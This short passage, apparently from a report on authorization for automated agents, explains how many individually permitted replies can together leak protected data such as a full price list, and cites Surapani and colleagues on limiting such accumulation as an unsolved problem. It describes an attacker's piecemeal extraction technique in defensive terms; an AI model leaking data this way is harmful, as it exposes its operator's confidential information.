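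Small permitted actions can also add up. A reply that reveals one price may do little damage, but a hundred such replies could reveal the whole price list. Surapani and colleagues name limiting this accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in authorization. A daily cap on messages is easy to enforce and would slow the attacker. Limiting how much a recipient can learn over several months is much harder, because the software has to recognize when separate answers together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.
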